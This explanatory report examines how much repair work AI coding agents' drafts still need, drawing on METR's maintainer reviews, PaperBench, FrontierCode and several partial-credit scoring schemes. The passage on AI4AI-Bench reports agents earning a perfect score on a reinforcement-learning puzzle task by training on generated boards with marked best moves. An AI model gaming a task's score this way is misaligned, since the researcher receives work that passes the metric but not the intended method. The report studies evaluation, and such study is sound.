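A failed draft is quick to repair when the error is local, visible and cheap to test.

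An error is local if the rest of the draft doesn't depend on it. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had added a new file to its patch by hand and gave the file's length as 77 lines instead of 81. The submitted file was cut short and the project no longer built. Correcting that number would fix the error. An agent in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* produced a draft that could not be fixed by correcting a single line. It misread a bug in how the web framework Django represents a certain type of value and tried to change how Django queries databases. Its attempts became more complicated but never reached the cause.

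In research code, the number of wrong lines can be a poor measure of how much work it takes to fix a mistake. If an agent mislabels an axis, the researcher changes one line and redraws the plot. If it lets test images leak into the training set, the code fix may also be one line, but she then has to retrain every model and rewrite the results. Edit similarity would be close to 1 in both cases.

How visible a mistake is affects review time more than repair time. The build failure above was easy to notice. By contrast, another agent studied by Wang and colleagues wrote a method to reject invalid settings and assumed that the program would call it, but the program never did. This is almost the same mistake as the dead switch in the ablation example. A third agent had to reserve certain tags on a discussion forum for privileged users. It guessed that the check should be case-sensitive, so an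 ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The benchmark's tests don't check for this, and most people wouldn't check for it either.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives a sense of how far noticing and repairing can come apart. Agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing a video game, together with checks that were supposed to raise an alarm if something went wrong. After a change in conditions made the programs fail, OpenAI's Codex agent repaired 161 of the 169 failures that its own checks had missed, without being told what had changed. It could do the repair, but it needed someone to tell it to look. (Two other models often failed at the repair itself.)

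How long an error takes to correct depends partly on how quickly the researcher can check whether she has fixed it. Rebuilding a project to check a fix might take a minute. If she has to train a model overnight to check each guess about what went wrong, three wrong guesses take three nights, however small the final correction is. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from programming benchmarks to research, where there is often no quick and reliable test.

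Failed drafts also tend to be longer than successful ones, so the reviewer has more to search. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, reports that failed patches were longer for every agent but one. With Codex 5.3, the median was 758 changed lines for failures and 485 for successes. In *AgenticRepair* (2026), a study of an agent that fixes security flaws, failed patches had a median of 47.5 changed lines across two files, compared with 32 lines in one file for successful patches. Part of the difference may be due to harder tasks needing longer patches.

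### When finding the error takes longer than starting again

The case against keeping failed drafts is that a person has to understand the problem before she can tell what is wrong with someone else's solution, and by then she may have done most of the work. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, found some support for this. They asked two groups of developers to repair faults in C programs and told both groups which line was defective. One group also received five automatically generated patches for that line, one of which was correct. This group was no faster than the other and didn't produce more correct repairs. Its members spent much of their effort understanding the fault and how the patches related to the original code.

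In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020) divided 30 developers into three groups, who worked with no patches, with generated patches, or with generated patches and a tool for ruling out wrong ones. Developers answered the tool's questions, such as whether a certain line should run during a test, and the tool discarded patches that didn't fit the answers. Developers with the tool repaired 63% more bugs in 25% less time than those without patches, and 39% more bugs in 28% less time than those with only the patches. These figures imply that developers with only the patches repaired about 17% more bugs than those without patches and took about 4% longer, so most of the benefit came from help with ruling out wrong patches.

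The group with the tool did slightly better than the group without patches even on bugs where every patch was wrong, since a wrong patch can still point to the faulty code or contain part of the fix. However, Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which low-quality patches made developers perform worse. Their own study had only about ten people in each group, and the patches in both studies came from older repair tools that usually changed a few lines. A modern agent's patch takes longer to read, but the agent can answer questions about it.

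A researcher who finds that a draft has failed can make a rough calculation before trying to save it. Say that a rescue has probability q of working and takes time t if it does, and that she gives up after time s if it doesn't and then does the whole job in time H. The rescue is worth trying if q·t + (1 − q)·(s + H) is less than H, which means

q > s / (H − t + s)

For a six-hour job, if a successful rescue takes one hour and a failed one takes two, the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. For a one-hour job where either outcome takes half an hour, it is 50%. Long jobs are therefore better candidates for rescue, unless their errors are also much harder to find. If she gives up after one hour instead of two, the threshold for the six-hour job drops to 17%, but she will miss some errors she would have found in the second hour.

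## When a passing attempt cannot be used as it stands

The formula for a researcher's expected time includes F1, the repairs that a passing draft still needs. These can be substantial in a shared software project, because maintainers also want tests, documentation and code that others can follow. METR first estimated repair times for a handful of drafts, then asked maintainers to review almost 300 patches.

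### Repair times for 15 drafts

In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had already resolved these issues, each in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and it passed them in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

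METR then picked one attempt per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers counted an attempt as mergeable only if it had none of five kinds of problem, and no attempt met that standard.

| Problem | Drafts that failed the tests (11) | Drafts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
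| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two groups differ clearly only in the first row, which covers what the tests were supposed to check. Each of the four passing drafts counts for 25 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Every draft had at least three of the five problems, and three drafts had all five.

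One passing draft added a function for cutting a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The function behaved exactly like the maintainer's version, but it was longer and didn't use an existing function that did part of the job. The draft's tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that someone could fix the draft in 15 minutes.

The average estimate was 42 minutes for all 15 drafts and 26 minutes for the four that passed. METR doesn't give a figure for the 11 failing drafts, but the other two imply one:

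(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11 ≈ 48 minutes

A rough calculation from rough estimates suggests that a passing draft still left about a third of the original 78 minutes of work, and that a failing draft saved about 30 minutes before subtracting review time. One failing draft needed only 20 minutes of work because its only functional fault was ignoring custom settings. Another draft, whose core function was correct, needed 30 minutes of work on its tests, documentation and formatting.

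Repairs took 42 minutes on average, so a person saves time only if waiting and reviewing together take less than 36 minutes. If every draft had passed and needed the same repairs as the four that did, the average would have been 26 minutes. Reducing it further would require drafts that are better in ways the tests don't check.

Nobody carried out these repairs. METR's reviewers estimated the times and, like the programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study, had the human solution in front of them. The projects' original authors took no part, and METR describes the estimates as very rough and subjective. The failed issues may also have been longer than average, in which case those drafts saved more than 30 minutes.

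Better instructions might fix some of the problems. METR didn't mention documentation in its prompt, for example, and suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples could help. But it did tell the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, and about three quarters of the drafts still had formatting or typing errors.

### Acceptance by maintainers

The reviewers in the August study were METR's own staff. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks were much smaller than before, with human solutions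 that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study.

Maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, the most common problem in the August study.

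Reviewers disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier decisions, so a rejection is sometimes weak evidence that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged months or years before. Maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became a corrected rate of 50%.

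Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the corrected acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than the uncorrected one. The correction divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so these gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the acceptance rate was about 23% before the correction and 33% after it. Maintainers therefore rejected around 60% of passing patches, or 42% after the correction, which METR summarises as "roughly half".

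The correction is less precise than the gap's standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

The correction could also be biased. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make 68% too high and the corrected rates for AI too low. But dividing by 0.68 corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject by mistake, and also correcting for bad patches that they accept by mistake would widen the gap.

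The human patches also had an advantage, because developers usually revise their work after a first review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. For this reason, METR doesn't present the result as a comparison between people and AI, or as a limit on what the models can do. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards.

Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. METR repeated the analysis, counting every test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The corrected scores were again roughly half the pass rates. Before correction, the gap between the pass rate and the success rate shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about 11 of every 35 rejected patches that had passed the tests were at least close to acceptable. The maintainers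 judged that the other two thirds needed more than minor fixes.

These ratings are not repair times. METR asked maintainers how long each review took (R in the formula) and how long they would need to write the patch from scratch (H), but it did not report either result in its write-up.

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Adjusting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The check therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings about flawed tests in the same benchmark.

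### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

METR asked maintainers to choose a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other code, and the most serious was that it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. The last two are correctness failures that the tests missed, so maintainers didn't reject passing patches only as a matter of taste.

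The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. That progress probably reduced repair time, but a pass/fail score for mergeability would hide most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

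The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may reflect the reviewers' own strictness as much as the projects' standards. Maintainers often reviewed several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they did so.

METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so these estimates rely heavily on extrapolation. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not confident about how fast either horizon is growing.

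### Whether acceptance is rising more slowly

Across the five models, the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference also depends on which models METR includes. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at release, it falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

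Even if the difference is real, it could arise without maintainers accepting a shrinking share of passing patches. Based on the numbers of passing patches, the pass rate rose by roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches after correction, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year. That is 12 points slower, which is close to what METR measured.

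The post *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether acceptance had risen at all. One reader replied that METR had not consistently tested the companies' flagship models, and that the data ended before a noticeable improvement around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers, also expects the gap to matter less over time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argued that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. This estimate assumes the time horizon for acceptable work doubles as fast as the one for passing tests, which METR's data can't establish.

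### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated either METR study with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and specified what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch scores 0 if it misses any essential requirement; otherwise, its score also depends on less important qualities. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100.

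Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. These figures are averages of partial scores, not shares of mergeable patches. But a patch scores 0 unless it meets every essential requirement, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met them all.

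That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Cognition chose difficult tasks, and automatic checks and language models, rather than the maintainers, applied the maintainers' criteria. The published scores also don't include a pass rate on tests alone for the same attempts. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the ranking, which includes its own model, SWE-2.

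An essential fault can be small, as in a FrontierCode task that required sending all of a program's warnings through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and the ordinary error output for the remaining lines. The user would see the same text, but if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line would go to a different place from the rest. The patch therefore scores 0, although anyone who noticed the fault could probably correct it in a minute or two.

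Acceptance rates from real projects look much better than METR's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and finds that projects merged 64% of bug fixes overall and 82% of those from OpenAI's Codex. These figures include code that people repaired before merging. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests by agents from 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, fixed what needed fixing and merged it. Many of these merges succeeded with human help, and they don't show how good the first draft was or how long the repairs took.

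Code can also be merged without doing what it is supposed to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen made the software faster, while nine brought no significant gain or slowed it down.

METR adds that projects may change their standards as agents write and review more code, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Three in four maintainers already used AI tools to help check incoming changes, which could make minor faults easier to fix. But people running large projects also estimated that close to a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and burnout was their main worry. These maintainers may become less willing to repair someone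 else's draft.

### Which standards matter for throwaway research code

METR cautions that stdlib-js and hypothesis are mature projects with hundreds of contributors, and that many programming jobs don't need such high standards. A researcher who writes a script to make one graph may never show the script to anyone. She can ignore most formatting errors and write only a short note on how she ran it, as long as she records the settings that produced the graph.

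Correctness matters at least as much in a one-off analysis as in a shared project, because a user will probably report a bug in a popular library, while a bug in the analysis may go straight into a paper. A researcher would also have to reject the patches that METR's maintainers rejected because they didn't work. Damage to other code matters less if the script stands alone, but it matters no less if the agent has edited a data-loading function that five other experiments use.

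The usual standard for test coverage is probably excessive for a throwaway script, but the researcher still needs some way to catch a wrong result. Tests written by the agent may not be enough. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by agents and found that 80.2% had weak checks or no explicit checks of the program's behaviour. FrontierCode addresses this by running the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A researcher can do something similar. In the ablation example, one test comparing the model with the extra term on and off would have shown that the switch did nothing before training began.

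Code quality matters to the extent that she will read or change the code again. The `LOG_WARNING` fault would be harmless in a script she runs once, and so would the duplicated training script in the ablation example if she never changed the model again. But untidy code takes longer to review, even if she deletes it soon afterward.

Some programmers deliberately accept lower quality. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that a large professional project would merge most of his AI-assisted pull requests. In his one-person project, he merges everything automatically and deals with problems when they arise, to move faster.

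Lower standards don't necessarily increase the time an agent saves, because they also make the job quicker to do by hand. Suppose that tests, documentation and formatting took up half of the 78 minutes that METR's maintainers needed on average, and that reviewing a draft takes 15 minutes. If a passing draft needs 26 minutes of repairs to meet the project's standard, it saves 78 − 15 − 26 = 37 minutes, an uplift of 1.9x. A researcher who needs only working code would take 39 minutes by hand. If the draft works without repairs, she saves only 24 minutes, even though the uplift rises to 2.6x.

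## How partial-credit scores are built

Partial credit can distinguish a failed draft that needs ten more minutes of work from one that needs ten more hours, but only if the evaluator grades something related to the remaining work. Some evaluators break a task into requirements and grade each one. Others measure how good the final result is.

### Weighted rubric trees

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The OpenAI team gave each agent a paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors, but not the original code or the rubric. The agent had to write all the code, including a script that runs the experiments. The team then ran this script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed into a file.

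Each paper has its own rubric in the form of a tree. The requirement at the top is a successful replication of the whole paper. Below it are requirements for each main contribution, and these branch into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The smallest requirements, called leaves, score 1 or 0. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types:

- Code Development leaves check whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
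- Execution leaves check whether the script actually carried out a step.
- Result Match leaves check whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

One of the papers contains an ablation that removes a term from its method. An Execution leaf in the paper's rubric requires the agent to have run this ablation and recorded the scores. A Result Match leaf requires those scores to be lower than the full method's, as in the paper.

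An agent that matches every result has replicated the paper, so Result Match leaves would be enough for a pass/fail verdict. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to reward progress towards a result. They didn't rely on Code Development leaves alone because a grader can't fully verify code without running it.

Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

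score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a paper is graded on a main comparison with weight 2 and an ablation with weight 1. Each has a code leaf and an execution leaf with weight 1 each, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent writes all the code and runs the comparison, but its results don't match the paper's, and it never runs the ablation. The comparison scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the ablation 1/4 = 0.25, so the total is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/3, or about 0.42, even though the agent reproduced none of the paper's results.

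PaperBench weights each requirement by how important it is to the paper, not necessarily by how hard it is to meet. A score of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean 42% of the work is done.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main test at launch, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% with a harness that kept it from ending its run early. Claude's credit came almost entirely from code. It scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

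The team also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and only the best person on each paper continued after the first week. On the three papers with complete data, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead early on, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Even the human attempts scored 72.4% for code and only 8.9% for results, so a researcher who took over one of them would still have to run most of the experiments.

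Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, at about $66 per submission. To check it, they graded attempts at five papers themselves, leaf by leaf, and measured how well the model's verdicts matched theirs using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of the model's passes that were right with the share of true passes that it found. The model scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random marking gets 0.49. Its F1 was 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution leaves, and lowest, at 0.72, on Code Development leaves, which gave agents nearly all their credit.

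A variant called PaperBench Code-Dev grades only the Code Development leaves and skips running the code, which reduces the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. o1 scored 43.4% on this variant, but its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Code-Dev scores are therefore a weak guide to whether the code would run and produce the right results.

These launch scores are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer model's performance. OpenAI later included a ten-paper version of PaperBench in its tests of GPT-5.2-Codex. The most comparable figures for current models come from *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark with 93 replication tasks from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of 59.1%, scoring 72.7% for modelling, 69.4% for execution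 and 52.8% for validation. If these categories are roughly comparable to PaperBench's, agents now get much further than writing code. But averages vary widely by field, from 34% for research on radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

An agent can score well on understanding a method and still produce wrong results. On *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 physics replications, the best agent scored 34% overall and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. Several agents did moderately well at following instructions and understanding the method but consistently failed to reproduce the data accurately.

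### Results scaled between reference points

Some research tasks have a result that the evaluator can measure directly, such as a model's accuracy. The evaluator then needs a common scale for measurements from different tasks. The simplest method is to set a starting solution at 0 and a reference solution at 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

If the starting code is 60% accurate and the reference solution is 80% accurate, a draft with 74% accuracy scores 0.7. A draft with 84% accuracy scores 1.2, unless the evaluator caps the score at 1.

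METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scores work on a scale set by reference points. Starace and colleagues note that on most of its tasks, agents have access to the function that scores their work. They can try an idea, see whether the score rises and keep the best version. But researchers rarely have a function that captures everything they want from a piece of work.

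*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate scale. It gives agents ten research code repositories, each with a working algorithm for training or modifying a model, and asks them to improve the algorithm. An agent has four hours, during which it can test ideas on a quick approximate measure. The evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the resulting model with an evaluation the agent could not access. For a baseline, they run the original code under the same conditions.

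The obvious pass/fail test is whether the new code beats the baseline. Chi and colleagues object that the result is only "one bit", a yes or no that hides how far the code beat the baseline or fell short of it. They also want developers to be able to train agents on these tasks by rewarding better attempts. If most attempts fail and every failure scores 0, developers can't use the scores to reward the failures that came closer.

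Their score uses three reference points: the result u of a model that has learned nothing about the task, the baseline b, and the best possible result o. For an attempt with result x,

- if x is no better than the baseline, score = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ(u)) / (φ(b) − φ(u))
- if x is better than the baseline, score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(o) − φ(b))

The function φ puts each metric on a scale where higher is better and equal steps count as equal progress. Scores are limited to between 0 and 1, and an attempt that produces no model gets 0.

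In one task, the agent improves the training of a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Guessing gets a raw score of 50, the baseline gets 74.9, and a perfect model would get 100. For this task, φ leaves the raw scores unchanged. An attempt with a raw score of 77.1 received a partial-credit score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.2/25.1 = 0.179, and another that fell to 64.4 received 0.1 × 14.4/24.9 = 0.058.

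The choice of φ matters more when the metric is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so Chi and colleagues use the logarithm as φ. One attempt reduced perplexity from a baseline of 53.4 to 16.2. On the logarithmic scale, that is 30% of the distance from the baseline to the best possible perplexity, which is 1, so the attempt scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Without the logarithm, it would be 71% of the distance.

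The mean score across 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 of them scored below 0.1, the original code's score. Claude Opus 5 had the highest mean of the six models, at 0.250.

This scale shows how good a result is, but it is a weaker guide to how much of a researcher's work is done. On the preference task, a one-point gain raises the score about nine times as much above the baseline as below it, because Chi and colleagues placed the baseline at 0.1. The scale can also make useful progress look small when the optimum is far away. On an image classification task, the best attempt raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1% but scored only 0.143, because the optimum is 100%. That gain may still be useful, depending on the researcher's project.

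A high-scoring attempt may not be what the researcher wanted. One repository uses reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles, so the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Agents got a perfect score by instead generating boards with the best move marked at each step and training the model to imitate those moves. A researcher who only needs a good puzzle solver could use that draft immediately, but one studying reinforcement learning would have to start again.

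A continuous scale can also have a sharp drop at the bottom. Nineteen attempts scored 0. In 11 of them, the agent submitted a complete code change that ran but left no usable result, most often because it didn't save a model the evaluator could load. Some of those drafts may have needed only a small correction and another training run.

### Checkpoints and prerequisites

Evaluators can also divide a task into a short list of checkpoints. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, call their version the Graceful Degradation Score. Their 396 tasks each have three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1:

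score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is 1 if the agent completed the subtask correctly and 0 if it didn't. One task is to fix a program that sends far too many queries to its database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two subtasks scores 0.60 for a program that runs fast but damages its data. An agent that finds the cause but changes nothing scores 0.45, because it also gets credit for keeping the data intact.

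Research tasks can have many more checkpoints. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 replications of findings from the social and behavioural sciences, in which the agent doesn't receive the new data it needs. It divides each replication into three stages and has 3,128 checkpoints in total, about 80 per replication.

A checkpoint is sometimes worthless if an earlier one failed. A tidy table of accuracies is no use if the model was never trained properly. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WebArena-Pro*, handle this with a dependency graph, which records the prerequisites of each requirement. If a prerequisite fails, everything that depends on it fails too. The partial score is the share of requirements that are still met:

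score = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

WebArena-Pro has 300 tasks in web applications such as file storage, email and customer databases. In one task, the agent has to find a meeting's new date in a chat history and record it in a file. The rubric requires it to view the chat history, type the right name for a new file, write the correct date and leave the file in the right place. Suppose the date counts only if the file is in the right place. An agent that reads the chat and writes the correct date in a file with the wrong name would then meet only one of the four requirements and score 0.25, even though a person could rename the file in a few seconds.

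An attempt succeeds only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each run in its own company's harness, both succeeded on 62.3% of tasks. Their average partial scores were 75.0% and 73.5%, so their failed attempts scored about 34% and 30% on average.

Those averages include drafts that were almost finished. Kimi 3.1 Pro collected the details for a sales order and filled it in, but used up its 50 steps before saving it. A person would only have had to check the order and save it, whatever credit the rubric gave.

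PaperBench's rubrics list requirements after the ones they depend on, but don't specify which earlier requirements are necessary for each. Starace and colleagues suggest dependency graphs as a future improvement.

A stricter rule is to make some items mandatory, so that missing any of them reduces the whole score to 0:

score = m × (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ)

Here m is 1 if the draft meets every mandatory item and 0 otherwise. FrontierCode works similarly, so the patch that mishandled long warnings got no credit.

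### Two drafts that both score 0.9

All these scores assume some relationship between meeting requirements and doing useful work, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new image classifier with an older one. The job would take five hours of her time, plus a night of model training. A rubric divides it into ten equally weighted items.

| Requirement | Her time by hand (minutes) |
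|---|---|
| 1. Load and clean the images | 40 |
| 2. Keep test images out of the training data | 15 |
| 3. Write the code for the new classifier | 60 |
| 4. Write the code for the older classifier | 30 |
| 5. Train both from three seeds | 20 |
| 6. Measure accuracy on the test images | 20 |
| 7. Report the spread across seeds | 10 |
| 8. Plot the accuracies | 10 |
| 9. Record the settings | 15 |
| 10. Write a page on the findings | 80 |

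In one draft, only the plot is missing. She makes it in ten minutes and is done.

In the other, the plot is there, but the agent has let some of the test images into the training data. The classifiers' accuracy therefore no longer shows how well they handle new images, and the comparison is invalid. The other nine items still pass. Training finished, the tables are complete, and the page describes the numbers correctly.

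Both drafts score 0.9. To repair the second, she spends 15 minutes separating the images properly, 5 restarting the training, 10 rerunning the measurements and the plot, and 60 rewriting the page. That takes 90 minutes, nine times as long as fixing the missing plot, and she has to wait another night for the results.

The difference grows when the researcher reviews the draft. She will notice a missing plot immediately, but she might need an hour to find the leak, or miss it and publish a false result. The grader finds the leak because item 2 requires checking for it.

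Changing the scoring rule has very different effects on the two drafts:

| Scoring rule | Plot missing | Test images leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half the total weight on item 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Item 2 mandatory | 0.90 | 0 |
| Equal weights with prerequisites | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Weights based on time by hand | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Time by hand with prerequisites | 0.97 | 0.48 |
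| Actual repair time | 0.97 | 0.70 |

### What each rule costs

Adjusting the weights takes little work once a rubric exists, but writing the rubric may take much more. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours and needed help from one of the paper's authors. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. A heavily weighted item can also give credit to the wrong draft. An empty folder contains no leaked images, so a grader who applied item 2 literally would give it 0.5.

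Making item 2 mandatory prevents this, because the empty folder would earn only that item's ordinary weight of 0.1. The evaluator just has to decide which failures make a result unusable. But a score of 0 suggests that the leaky draft is worthless, when it would save her 210 minutes of work before subtracting review time. A score of 0 is sensible if the evaluator wants to know whether someone can rely on the draft without checking it.

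Mandatory items also need a reliable grader. In WebArena-Pro, the model used as the final grader agreed with human annotators on 89.5% of requirements. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a good item 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A flawless draft with five mandatory items would then have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of scoring 0. If those five items were ordinary ones of equal weight, the same grader would give the draft 0.9 on average.

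With prerequisites, the leak also makes the training, the accuracies, the spread, the plot and the page fail, so four of the ten items pass. Someone has to work out which items depend on which, which is easy for ten items but harder for a PaperBench rubric, with its average of 416 leaves. Scoring with prerequisites also treats every dependent item as if it had to be redone from scratch. Most of the agent's scripts still work after she separates the images, so she has less to do than a score of 0.40 suggests.

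Without prerequisites, weighting items by how long a person takes to do them makes the problem slightly worse, although it sounds closer to what the researcher wants. Separating the images takes only 15 of the 300 minutes, so the leaky draft's score rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The time an item takes to do can be very different from the time it takes to fix once other work depends on it. This weighting also requires at least one person to do each task by hand and record the time spent on each part.

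To avoid this, the evaluator can time the repair of the whole draft:

credit = 1 − repair time / time by hand

The score is 0 if repairing the draft takes longer than doing the job from scratch. By this measure, the passing drafts in METR's study of 15 attempts would score roughly 0.67 and the failing ones 0.38, using METR's rough estimates of repair time. This kind of credit also fits directly into the earlier formula for time saved. If the researcher waits M minutes and reviews for R minutes, a draft saves her

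credit × H − M − R

minutes. No other score in the table can be used this way. If she needs an hour to find the leak and does other work while the agent runs, the leaky draft saves her 0.70 × 300 − 60 = 150 minutes.

The drawback is that people have to repair every draft. With 20 tasks, three attempts at each and 90 minutes per repair, testing each agent takes 90 hours of skilled work. Repairers also get faster as they learn a task, so the same person shouldn't repair all three attempts at it unless the evaluator adjusts for this.

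An evaluator could instead time repairs on a sample of drafts and use the times to set the weights. If a leak usually takes 90 minutes to repair in a 300-minute job, item 2 gets a weight of 0.3. This works as long as each draft has only one serious fault. A draft with a leak and a badly written page would lose credit for the page twice, although the researcher would rewrite it only once.

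## How the scoring rule changes levels, rankings and trends

Measuring how long it takes to repair a draft is expensive, so evaluators usually publish a pass rate, an average partial-credit score, or both. Even when calculated from the same attempts, the two scores can differ widely, rank agents differently, and show different rates of improvement.

### Different scores for the same attempts

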